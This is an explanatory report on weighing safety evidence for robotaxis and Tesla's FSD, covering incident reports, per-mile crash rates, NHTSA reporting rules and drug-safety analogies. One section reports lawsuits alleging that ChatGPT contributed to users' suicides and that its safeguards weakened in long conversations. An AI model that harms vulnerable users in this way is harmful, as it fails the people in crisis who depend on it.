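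But many outsiders have interests of their own. News outlets attract readers with alarming stories. Tray Gober, who told The Texas Tribune (2026) that self-driving cars aren't ready for the roads, is a personal injury lawyer specializing in vehicle crashes. Austin's officials want more access to company data and a clearer way to cite violations, in a state that largely prevents cities from regulating these cars. Independent reports are also still subject to selection bias. Asking whether someone other than the source can check the evidence is more useful than asking whether the source is independent.

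### The Santa Monica crash

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, had video from the car and a school camera. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was driving at 17 mph past a queue of five cars on the other side of the road. The girl got out of the last car and hurried across the road in front of it. The Waymo car braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

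Five days later, Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) stated that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its safety benefit.

The model is called NIEON, for a driver who is non-impaired and has "eyes always on the conflict". Its response times come from data on human drivers who were watching the road when a danger arose, and it responds later when the danger takes longer to develop. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo can make the standard stricter or looser by adjusting the response time. Waymo uses a stricter setting for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles.

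NIEON is demanding in one way, since real drivers are often distracted. But it tests only how a driver reacts to a danger, and the simulated driver approaches just as the Waymo car did. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that a careful driver would have slowed down before the girl appeared. There were other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had used "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time.

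Waymo's own figures suggest that the approach speed mattered a great deal. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 253 (from 289 to 36). The square of 15 is only 225, so a car approaching at 15 mph and braking just as hard over the same distance would have stopped before reaching the girl. A human with the model's slower reactions would have had to approach at roughly 10 mph to stop in time. These estimates are rough because Waymo rounded the speeds and a slower car would have met the girl at a different point in her crossing. Waymo's car may well have reacted faster than an attentive human and still have approached too fast.

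Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) raises four problems with Koopman's standard. After any crash, someone can argue that the car should have been going slower, but a company needs to know in advance how much caution is enough. The explanations that regulators demand after crashes could become rules, until robotaxis avoid busy streets altogether. Nobody asks professional human drivers to account for every cue they noticed, although the article gives this objection little weight. Stricter standards could delay cars that are already safer than the average driver. But the article accepts that the warning signs in Santa Monica were obvious beforehand. It recommends fixed requirements for places such as school zones and, elsewhere, a rule that a bad outcome doesn't automatically imply fault.

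Waymo had published the model's general design, so outsiders could check that, but they couldn't reproduce its 14 mph result for this crash without knowing when the girl came into view and how far away the car was. The Robot Report noted that the claim was hard to verify because Waymo hadn't released any video, and Cummings called for the video's release in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). NHTSA asked Waymo for video from at least 30 seconds before contact and for the number of times each car had driven through a school zone, which would supply the denominator for an incident rate. The public copy of Waymo's reply appears to withhold the answers.

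Waymo also uses NIEON for much broader claims. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) simulated reconstructed fatal crashes and found that in every one, the risk of serious injury was lower with Waymo's software than with NIEON. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor to NIEON, developed with Delft University of Technology, as a "careful, competent" human benchmark for avoiding collisions. Waymo employed four contributors to the underlying paper, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), and funded part of the university's research.

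## The case for giving each kind of evidence a different job

A third view is that incident reports should be used to find problems and per-mile figures to measure how much risk there is, and that errors come from using one for the other's purpose. Concluding from Austin's 248 logged incidents that robotaxis are worse than human drivers treats a list of problems as a measurement. It is also a mistake to conclude from Waymo's low injury rate that its cars handle school buses well. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's recall filing on the school bus problem reported no collisions, so even a perfectly accurate crash rate would not have revealed it.

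Drug regulators have worked this way for decades, and NHTSA uses a similar argument to defend how it collects crash reports.

### NHTSA's early-warning system

In March 2026, NHTSA invited comments on its plan to extend the Standing General Order for three years. Virginia's transportation department and IIHS both asked it to collect mileage so that anyone could turn the crash counts into rates. NHTSA declined in May, describing the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for safety defects and saying it had not designed the program for like-for-like comparisons between technologies.

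NHTSA argued that requiring companies to report mileage would change the order's focus and give them more work, and that it can demand mileage from a company during an investigation. It turned down other requests on similar grounds, saying that near-miss reports would add to the burden and that independent verification would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh.

These are reasonable priorities for a warning system. An investigator who reads that a robotaxi drove into floodwater can start asking questions without knowing how far the fleet has driven.

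The argument about burden is less convincing. Virginia Department of Transportation (2026) limited its request to commercial ADS operators, which own their fleets and already track mileage electronically. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report ADS crashes each year. If each also filed a monthly mileage report, and each report took two hours (the time NHTSA allows for a crash report), this would add about 1,600 hours of work a year, or 8% of the 19,208 hours the agency estimates for the whole program. Breaking the mileage down by place and road type would take longer.

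Virginia also pointed out that a technology with ten reported crashes may be safer than one with two, depending on how far each has driven. Mileage would also help with early warning, because when reports of a fault double in six months, an investigator needs to know whether the fleet has doubled too. NHTSA relied on Waymo's mileage when it began its school bus investigation in 2025.

Other commenters accepted the order's purpose but thought it missed too many warnings. AAMVA (2026), which represents state motor vehicle agencies, objected to the exemption for minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi. A robotaxi that fails to avoid a foreseeable collision may have a fault even if the other driver caused the crash, and a pattern of such crashes could reveal the fault before anyone is badly hurt. Virginia agreed, citing a 2021 study by N. J. Goodall that found other vehicles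 rear-ended automated vehicles at five times the national rate. NHTSA replied that, in its experience reading thousands of reports, minor collisions seldom lead to anything it can act on.

The Texas Department of Transportation (2026) suggested prioritizing incidents that impede emergency crews, buses or trains, or in which someone has to move the robotaxi. Many of these involve no crash.

Consumer Reports (2026) was more concerned about crashes that companies never hear of, because the duty to report begins only when a company has notice. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise driver assistance two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not set up that program to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants to require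 any company technically able to monitor its vehicles to identify crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, which already covers information from any source.

Consumer Reports, AAMVA and Texas did not ask for mileage. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected to the order in its current form, arguing in part that crash data without mileage or vehicle numbers are of limited use. But it recommended that NHTSA drop Level 2 systems from the order and exclude minor property damage, which would remove reports instead of adding those figures.

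NHTSA may have to reconsider the question because it plans to make the order a permanent regulation. The federal regulatory agenda entry *View Rule* describes a separate planned rule that would seek comment on how to assess ADS safety, and NHTSA intends to identify metrics for tracking safety outcomes.

### Matching the measurement to the claim

Hung-Yu Lin and colleagues make the general argument in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, published in September 2026. They accept that regulators' data can be accurate and useful, but they worry that people use data collected for monitoring to compare systems without checking whether it can support that use. They describe four kinds of mismatch, shown here with robotaxi examples.

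| Mismatch | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The outcome measured is not the ability claimed | Citing a low injury rate as proof that robotaxis respond well at emergency scenes |
| Exposure | The count has no suitable denominator | Treating a tripling of crashes as worse driving when the fleet has also grown |
| Domain | The claim goes beyond the conditions measured | Using a record from city streets to predict safety on freeways |
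| Capture | Differences in recording look like differences in driving | Comparing robotaxis with human drivers by counting bystanders' videos |

Dividing by miles corrects only the exposure mismatch, so a per-mile figure can still have the other three mismatches. Miles may also be the wrong measure of exposure, as they are for blocked ambulances.

California's disengagement reports are easily misused to rank companies. A disengagement occurs when a test vehicle's automation hands control to the human driver or the driver takes over. A company that tests on difficult streets, or tells its drivers to intervene early, will look worse on miles per disengagement than one that does neither. The California DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. They also leave out testing on private roads, in simulation and in other states.

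Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect data to a claim. The evaluator begins with the claim and then works out what data it needs. Suppose a city wants to know whether robotaxis obstruct emergency crews more often than human drivers do. It would first have to define an obstruction, perhaps as a vehicle delaying a crew by more than 30 seconds. The denominator would be the number of active emergency scenes that each group of vehicles encountered. The result would apply only to that city and to the software in use at the time. Crews would have to log obstructions by human drivers and robotaxis in the same way. The contract would also state who classified the events and who could inspect the records.

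Austin's dashboard can't support this comparison because it covers only automated vehicles. The city could change its logs from now on, but it probably can't recover past obstructions by human drivers that nobody recorded, so the paper recommends deciding what to record before a system is deployed.

The contract is still a proposal, and the paper does not test it on real data. Much of the contract overlaps with the RAVE checklist for crash-rate studies. Its main advantage over the checklist is that it also applies to claims unrelated to crashes.

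### How drug safety divides the work

Before regulators approve a drug, its manufacturer usually has to test it in randomized trials. Researchers assign some patients to the drug and others to a placebo or an existing treatment, then count side effects in both groups. Because they know how many people are in each group, they can calculate rates and compare them.

Drug trials are often too small to detect rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Regulators therefore also collect reports of suspected side effects once the drug is on sale. Patients and most doctors report voluntarily, while manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. These reports can reveal rare harms, but nobody knows what fraction of cases people report, and the reports don't show how many patients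 took the drug without trouble.

One common way to search such reports is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and S. Davis described in 2001. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular side effect with the share among all other drugs:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that link the drug to the side effect, and *b* is the number of other reports about the drug. The letters *c* and *d* are the corresponding counts for all other drugs.

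Suppose a database holds 200 reports about a new drug, 20 of which mention liver injury, and 100,000 reports about other drugs, 2,000 of which mention it. Liver injury appears in 10% of the new drug's reports and 2% of the others, so the PRR is 5.

A PRR of 5 does not mean that the new drug makes liver injury five times as likely, because every number in the formula is a count of reports, not patients. Suppose a new coating on the pill prevents nausea and eliminates 100 of the 180 other reports. Liver injury now accounts for 20 of 100 reports, and the PRR doubles to 10, although just as many patients have liver injuries. The ratio can also hide a danger. If a drug caused ten times as many side effects of every kind, *a* and *b* would both rise tenfold and the PRR would stay the same.

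A robotaxi fleet that seldom crashes will have few crash reports, so blocked ambulances will make up a larger share of the complaints about it, even if it blocks no more ambulances than another fleet.

A high PRR is therefore a signal, a pattern that justifies an investigation but doesn't measure a risk. Evans and colleagues looked for combinations with at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which roughly means that chance alone would produce such a difference less than 5% of the time. Among 15 newly marketed drugs in the United Kingdom, 481 combinations met these conditions. About 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illness, and 17% needed further evaluation. The method found many real side effects, but someone still had to investigate each signal to tell which ones were real.

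The withdrawal of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, shows how the whole process can work. In trials before its approval in 1998, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a bowel obstruction called intussusception, compared with 1 of about 4,600 in the control group. That difference could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999, a national reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition in vaccinated infants, and US health officials recommended suspending the vaccine's use while they investigated. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. In a 2001 study that compared affected infants with healthy ones, Trudy Murphy and colleagues estimated that the vaccine caused one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated.

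The 15 reports could not have produced that estimate, but they were enough to justify a suspension. A signal can be a good reason for temporary restrictions when the possible harm is serious, even before anyone has measured the risk.

### How publicity inflates reports

People are more likely to report a problem after hearing about it in the news. In the example above, suppose a television program about liver injury prompts doctors to report 40 older cases they had ignored. The drug now has 60 liver reports out of 240, and its PRR rises from 5 to 12.5 even though no new injuries have occurred.

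Something similar happened in New Zealand after the maker of a thyroid medicine changed the tablet's inactive ingredients in 2007. The country had received 14 reports of side effects from the medicine in about 30 years, but more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the new tablets arrived. Kate Faasse and colleagues found in 2012 that reports rose after television coverage, especially reports of the symptoms the programs had mentioned. Tests found that the tablets contained the right amount of the active ingredient. Some patients may still have reacted badly to the change, but the reports can't show how many.

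A viral robotaxi video can have the same effect, because viewers learn what to look for and where to send their own clips. An increase in reports after such a video is weak evidence that the cars have become worse, but it may uncover older incidents worth investigating.

### The same division applies to chatbots

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. Of more than 800 million weekly users, about 0.15% (roughly 1.2 million people) had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% (roughly 560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

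Individual cases had reached the public through lawsuits and the press. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. On the same day, the company acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Seven more lawsuits followed that November, several of them over suicides.

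A lawsuit that includes chat records can reveal how a safeguard failed, but not how often. OpenAI's percentages don't show that either. People in crisis may turn to ChatGPT for help, and the 0.15% would be the same whether the chatbot calmed them or made them worse. OpenAI tested its updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found that 91% of the responses met its standards, up from 77% for the previous version. This test comes closer to measuring the chatbot's behavior, but OpenAI selected the conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate for ordinary users in crisis. Outsiders can't calculate that rate because only the company has the conversations.

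### Who supplies the denominator

The main objection to this division of work is that it leaves the developer to measure its own safety record unless someone else can obtain the mileage. In drug safety, the law generally requires trials before a drug goes on sale, and researchers can later count patients through prescription and insurance records that the manufacturer doesn't control. But no federal rule requires a robotaxi company to publish its mileage.

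IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. Cruise vehicles were involved in 50 of them, and vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in 10. IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company because only Waymo had volunteered its driverless mileage. Voluntary disclosure also favors flattering results, since a company with a poor crash rate can keep its mileage private.

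NHTSA's power to demand mileage during an investigation only partly answers this objection. The agency has to notice a problem first, and the public may never see the figures, as seems to have happened in the Santa Monica case.

Even if the federal files included mileage, they would need other changes before researchers could calculate comparable rates from them. IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA for monthly mileage by location, a single, current record of each crash, and injury categories that match those in police data. Virginia asked for access to unredacted reports because state officials need the exact date and place to match a company's report to a police record and check the report's accuracy.

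Lin and colleagues call the problem a tension between access and independence, because the organization with the best data often has the most to gain from the result. They would keep companies involved but require them to disclose their methods, and let outsiders repeat the analysis or work with the data under controlled conditions. A partnership between government and carmakers already does something similar for driver assistance. MITRE (2025), a nonprofit research organization, used mileage pooled from several manufacturers to study how well these systems work. Pooling may make companies more willing to share data, but no one can tell from a pooled rate which company has a problem.

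Lawmakers have been trying to require mileage reporting for more than two years. In a letter published by Rep. Kevin Mullin's office (2024), a group of them asked NHTSA to mandate it. Mullin introduced the AV Safety Data Act in July 2025, and Sen. Edward Markey's office (2026) announced a Senate version in January. The bill would require companies to report mileage and "unplanned stoppages", which would cover many of the blocked streets that crash reports leave out.

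The SELF DRIVE Act is a competing House bill from February 2026. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, it would require companies to report their total automated mileage every quarter for at least five years and would replace the Standing General Order with a new national database of serious crashes. Researchers could calculate better rates for those crashes, but NHTSA might lose the reports of minor crashes that AAMVA regards as early warnings.

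Waymo has backed mileage reporting and is not the obstacle to making it mandatory. Shaban (2025), in *Congressman wants to know how often driverless cars block police, public transit*, reported that the company had previously supported federal collection of mileage, though it would not comment on Mullin's bill. Waymo also endorsed IIHS's call for stronger reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). A company with a good crash rate has a reason to want its competitors to publish theirs. The industry's trade association has also proposed a national data repository, but Axios found in July that legislation remained stalled.

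For now, state rules are a partial substitute. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require data on mileage, immobilized vehicles and hard braking. The carmakers' alliance would support a national database only if it came with a ban on separate state and local reporting, and NHTSA also wants federal requirements to replace what it regards as a patchwork of state rules. If Congress overrode the state rules without requiring mileage nationally, regulators would have less mileage data for calculating incident rates than they have today.

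## Whether developer figures measure what they appear to: Tesla

A company's safety figure can mean little even if the company volunteers its mileage. Tesla reports crash rates for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, although no law requires it to. It has claimed that drivers using FSD have about seven times fewer major collisions than the average American driver. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission seeking approval for FSD in Europe, reports that North American customers drove about 1.9 billion miles with it in 2025, counting only cars with the Hardware 4 computer. Chance has little effect on crash rates over that many miles, so the dispute is about which crashes Tesla counts and what it compares them with.

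### How Tesla calculates the figure

Tesla's cars report crashes automatically. The company generally records a major collision when an airbag or another single-use safety device deploys. It attributes the collision to FSD if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before it. Tesla counts crashes regardless of fault, which Koopman calls good practice in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. It publishes the results as miles per collision, a format the RAVE checklist advises against.

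According to its safety page, Tesla calculates the human benchmark by dividing all the miles driven in the United States by the number of vehicles involved in crashes in a federal database called CISS. That database samples police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed.

CISS has no breakdown by road type that matches Tesla's data, so Tesla splits the national rate between highways and other roads in the proportions it finds among manually driven Teslas. It estimates the national rate of minor collisions in a similar way. If manually driven Teslas had three minor collisions for every major one, Tesla would multiply the national rate of major collisions by three. Tesla's "U.S. average" for minor collisions is therefore an estimate based partly on its own cars, rather than a count of minor collisions nationwide. This matters because critics later used the figure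 against the company's robotaxis.

### Airbags and tow trucks

The largest known error comes from counting airbag crashes for Teslas but towed-vehicle crashes for the drivers they are compared with. Many crashes that disable a car are too gentle to set off an airbag. If human drivers have three towed-vehicle crashes for every airbag crash, a Tesla driver who crashes as often as everyone else would appear three times safer.

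A Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2026) republished in May found a real effect of roughly that size. Tesla executives claimed in 2025 that FSD was 10 times safer than human drivers. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both FSD and human drivers, and the tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold. Two other researchers checked the calculation. Benedetti said that FSD is not necessarily even three times safer, because Tesla's method has other flaws.

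Tesla had already fixed one problem with its tenfold claim, which pooled FSD with Autopilot, a simpler system meant for highways, where crashes are rarer. In November 2025 Tesla dropped Autopilot from the calculation and reported a sevenfold advantage, or about 85% fewer major collisions, but it kept the comparison with towed vehicles. If the correction for that comparison also applies to the newer figure, the advantage falls from sevenfold to a little over twofold.

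Tesla defends CISS as the closest match among three federal databases. Of the other two, one consists mostly of crashes with only property damage, and the other covers only deaths. This is a reasonable argument for choosing CISS, but it doesn't explain why Tesla used the total for all vehicles in the database. CISS also records which crashes involved an airbag, and Benedetti used those crashes.

Some of Tesla's choices make its cars compare less favorably with the average driver. Its benchmark counts only crashes reported to the police, and Tesla, unlike Waymo, doesn't raise it to account for unreported ones. The benchmark's mileage also includes heavy trucks, but CISS excludes many of their crashes, so the average driver looks somewhat safer than passenger-car drivers are.

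Data on Tesla's oldest cars also raise doubt about the threefold estimate. According to Koopman, Teslas from before 2014, which lack modern safety features, had one major collision per 776,000 non-highway miles, compared with one per 505,000 in Tesla's figure for the US average. Koopman suspects that better drivers, safer surroundings or missing crash reports explain the difference. But if the airbag mismatch alone made any car look three times safer, these cars should have gone about 1.5 million miles between collisions. Either their drivers set off airbags about twice as often as average, or the mismatch is smaller than threefold on those roads.

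### New cars and old ones

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, according to data cited by Reuters. Newer cars commonly have automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring, so almost any new car would beat the national average, and comparing FSD with that average favors FSD. In the November 2025 report, cars using FSD went 8.9 million highway miles between major collisions, against 1.5 million for the US average, an advantage of 5.9 times. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features went about 5 million miles. Koopman calculates that FSD's advantage over those cars is 1.8 times, or 44% fewer collisions.

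The comparison within Tesla's own fleet also removes the airbag mismatch, because Tesla counts both groups the same way. The two corrections overlap, so multiplying them together would be a mistake.

Tesla agrees that this is the best comparison, calling its fleet "the most direct and statistically valid" setting and saying the national average only reinforces the result. In the European submission, major collisions were 40% less frequent with FSD than in manual driving on local streets, 50% less on busier urban streets and 69% less on main roads. These differences are substantial but far smaller than the sevenfold claim.

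FSD's better safety figures could still come partly from where and when people use the software. In 2025, 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of miles in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. At Tesla's US average rates, that difference in roads would by itself make a group of drivers look about 17% safer overall. Tesla accounts for this by comparing each type of road separately, but drivers may also switch FSD off in heavy traffic or when the sun is low. Tesla's public safety page calls the improvement "clear and undeniable", but the company tells European regulators that it cannot adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its results are "not causal estimates".

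The cars may differ too. Tesla limited the FSD group to Hardware 4 vehicles but describes no such limit for the manual group, so the two groups' cars probably still differ somewhat in age. Even with identical cars, the result would reflect the supervising driver as well as the software.

### Crashes that drop out of the count

After a driver switches FSD off, Tesla counts a crash against the software only if it happens within five seconds. The federal crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. Tesla says five seconds allows for the time drivers need to recognize a hazard and take over. Koopman replies that a surprised driver can need much longer.

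The five-second window can only lower FSD's crash count, but nobody outside Tesla knows by how much. If Tesla counts the excluded crashes as manual driving, they also raise the manual crash rate in the fleet comparison. A 30-second window isn't obviously better, because a car at 60 mph travels half a mile in that time, compared with 440 feet in five seconds, and some crashes half a mile after a handover have nothing to do with the software. NHTSA chose a wide window to catch possible defects, not to assign causes. Tesla could show how much the choice of window matters by publishing the crash rate for both.

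Other crashes may never reach Tesla's database. A violent crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. These gaps also favor FSD in the comparison with the national average, because police reports don't depend on the car transmitting data. They matter less in the comparison with other Teslas, which lose data in the same way. No source estimates how many crashes are missing.

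NHTSA found a related problem while investigating FSD crashes in glare, fog and similar conditions. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla described limits in its data and labeling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. The agency believes these limits could have caused under-reporting of crashes in such conditions during part of the period.

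In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal sent NHTSA a letter raising the objections about airbags, vehicle age, the five-second window and lost telemetry (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They also asked whether the agency had ever checked Tesla's claims. These objections come from Reuters and Koopman, so the letter adds political weight but no new evidence. NHTSA had earlier referred Reuters to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, and the commission declined to comment. Tesla didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions.

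Reuters also interviewed nine former Tesla workers who had labeled video to train the software. They described clips of cars failing to stop for school buses or make way for emergency vehicles. Reuters didn't see the clips, and the workers saw only what managers assigned to them, so their accounts can't establish a failure rate. Four former employees said Tesla often started new projects in response to news stories and social media posts. In one case, a posted video showed light reflecting off a passenger's watch, blinding a camera and shutting FSD down. Tesla evidently finds some outside reports useful for locating faults, whether or not it considers them reliable as statistics.

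### A crash rate for the Austin robotaxis

Critics who calculated a crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis also had problems with comparisons. They took the number of crashes from the federal files and the mileage from a chart in Tesla's earnings report. In January 2026, Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* counted nine crashes up to November 2025 and put the mileage at about 500,000, which is one crash every 55,000 miles. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, put the mileage up to November at 700,000, so nine crashes would mean one every 78,000 miles.

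By February, the count had reached 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) credits this estimate to Electrek.

Fourteen is a small number of crashes, so the rate needs an interval. Under the exact Poisson method, the plausible long-run averages over this distance range from 7.65 crashes, which would give a 2.5% chance of seeing 14 or more, to 23.5, which would give a 2.5% chance of seeing 14 or fewer. Dividing 800,000 miles by each average gives a 95% interval from one crash every 105,000 miles to one every 34,000.

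Every human benchmark the critics used lies well outside that interval, so bad luck is not a good explanation for the gap. But the size of the gap depends on the benchmark. The table includes one the critics didn't use, the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

| Human benchmark | What it counts | Expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 crashes as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
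| One per 500,000 miles | Police-reported crashes | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| One per 303,000 miles | Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| One per 229,000 miles | Minor collisions, as Tesla estimates them | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| One per 200,000 miles | Police-reported crashes plus a rough allowance for unreported ones | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The 500,000-mile figure appears to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles. Correcting the unit cuts the multiple from nearly nine to about five.

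None of these benchmarks counts the same events as the federal files, in which a robotaxi that scrapes a pole at 1 mph can appear as a crash. Human drivers rarely call the police about such a scrape. It wouldn't count as one of Tesla's minor collisions either, if those are the events the European submission describes, because the submission's example of a low-severity collision is one that almost sets off the airbags. The 229,000-mile figure also has the opposite flaw of making human drivers look worse than they are, because Tesla scales it up from the rate of towed-vehicle crashes.

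The mileage is uncertain too. Gioino and Grzelewski both describe it as paid miles. If it leaves out driving between fares, the true crash rate is lower, because the federal files include crashes of empty cars. National benchmarks also include freeways, which are safer per mile than Austin's streets. On the other hand, all of these robotaxis carried safety monitors, who may have prevented some crashes.

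### What the crash narratives revealed

For almost a year, Tesla withheld the narrative in every robotaxi crash report as confidential business information, so nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could tell how many of the crashes were scrapes. It was the only robotaxi operator to do this. In May 2026 it refiled the reports without the redactions. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarized all the narratives up to March.

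In eight of the 17 crashes, another road user struck the Tesla, which was standing still in six of them. For instance, a pedicab clipped its mirror at a red light, and a turning city bus sideswiped it. In another eight, the Tesla hit a parked truck or an object, such as a metal chain across a parking lot entrance, a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street or an electrical pole behind the car. In the remaining crash, a dog ran into the Tesla at an intersection. Electrek, which had criticized Tesla's secrecy and crash rate, concluded that most of the crashes were not the software's fault. By this count, that is only narrowly true unless the two crashes under remote operators are also excluded.

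The narratives are Tesla's own account, and outsiders have no video to check them against. Still, they show that citing the total of 14 incidents as proof of bad driving was premature, because only seven involved the Tesla hitting an object or a parked vehicle, a rate of one every 114,000 miles. That rate isn't comparable with the benchmarks in the table, which include crashes where someone else hit the human driver.

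Counting injuries gives a more even comparison. Two of the 14 crashes caused a minor injury, one when an SUV rear-ended a Tesla creeping forward at 2 mph and the other when a car hit a fence. Tesla had first filed the SUV crash as property damage only. At Waymo's benchmark for Austin of 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have 2.6 injury crashes over the same distance. Tesla's rate of 2.5 per million miles has an uncertainty interval of 0.3 to 9.0, so it could be far better or far worse than the human rate.

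The same 800,000 miles make Tesla's robotaxis look almost nine times worse than human drivers, four times worse or about average, depending on the comparator. Tesla's sevenfold claim for FSD also depends on the comparison, and falls to about twofold under a different one. Both comparisons were uneven, because Tesla counted milder crashes for human drivers than for FSD, while its critics counted milder crashes for the robotaxis than for human drivers.

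### Crashes under remote operators

In two of the 17 crashes, a remote operator was driving. Both times the robotaxi had stopped and the safety monitor had asked for help. One operator drove over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph, and the other drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. By October 2026 there had been five such crashes, according to *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026).

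Lambert notes that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, but this is inevitable because the federal files contain only crashes. The crash rate depends on the total number of takeovers, which Tesla hasn't published. Five crashes in 50 takeovers would be an alarming 10%, but five in 5,000 would be 0.1%.

The five crashes are still some evidence about the software, because in four of them the car had stopped or couldn't proceed by itself, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla. The newsletter found no remote driver at the controls in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. Tesla listed its automated system as engaged in all five reports even though a remote operator was driving, and in two of them only the narrative mentions the operator. Anyone using only the coded data would have blamed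 the software for crashes that a person caused.

### The record up to November 2026

Tesla began removing the safety monitors in January 2026. On July 22, its AI chief said that the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The federal files include reports of several driverless crashes from May and June, so the claim depends on what "notable" means. If it means that someone was injured, a fleet as dangerous as Austin's human drivers would have had a 29% chance of driving that far without an injury.

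Favorable readings of the files can be just as unreliable. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, found two incidents in the June filings, and in both, another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla. But a fleet that causes one crash a month on average will cause none in more than a third of months.

By the end of September, Motorhead had counted 43 robotaxi crashes, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles, so they crashed about once every 83,000 miles, with an interval from 56,000 to 130,000. That interval overlaps the one for the first 14 crashes, so the data can't show whether the cars became safer or more dangerous after the monitors left.

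Motorhead concludes that Tesla's driverless cars are getting worse, because their crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But mileage grew faster than crashes. If Tesla's 380,000 miles ran to the end of June, the cars had a crash about every 63,000 miles until then and about every 90,000 miles afterwards. If the figure ran to the day of the announcement, the improvement is larger. The crash counts are too small, and the mileage too loosely dated, to prove an improvement, but they don't support Motorhead's conclusion.

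Newer reports still mix serious and trivial events. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes four driverless crashes and four with a human supervisor. One was a 53 mph collision with a car in Florida, with injuries listed as unknown, and another was contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph. Eight crashes in two months can't be converted to a per-mile rate without the Cybercab's mileage. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a robotaxi that drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph in September. The event is listed as a crash with hospitalization because a rider claimed to have sought medical care.

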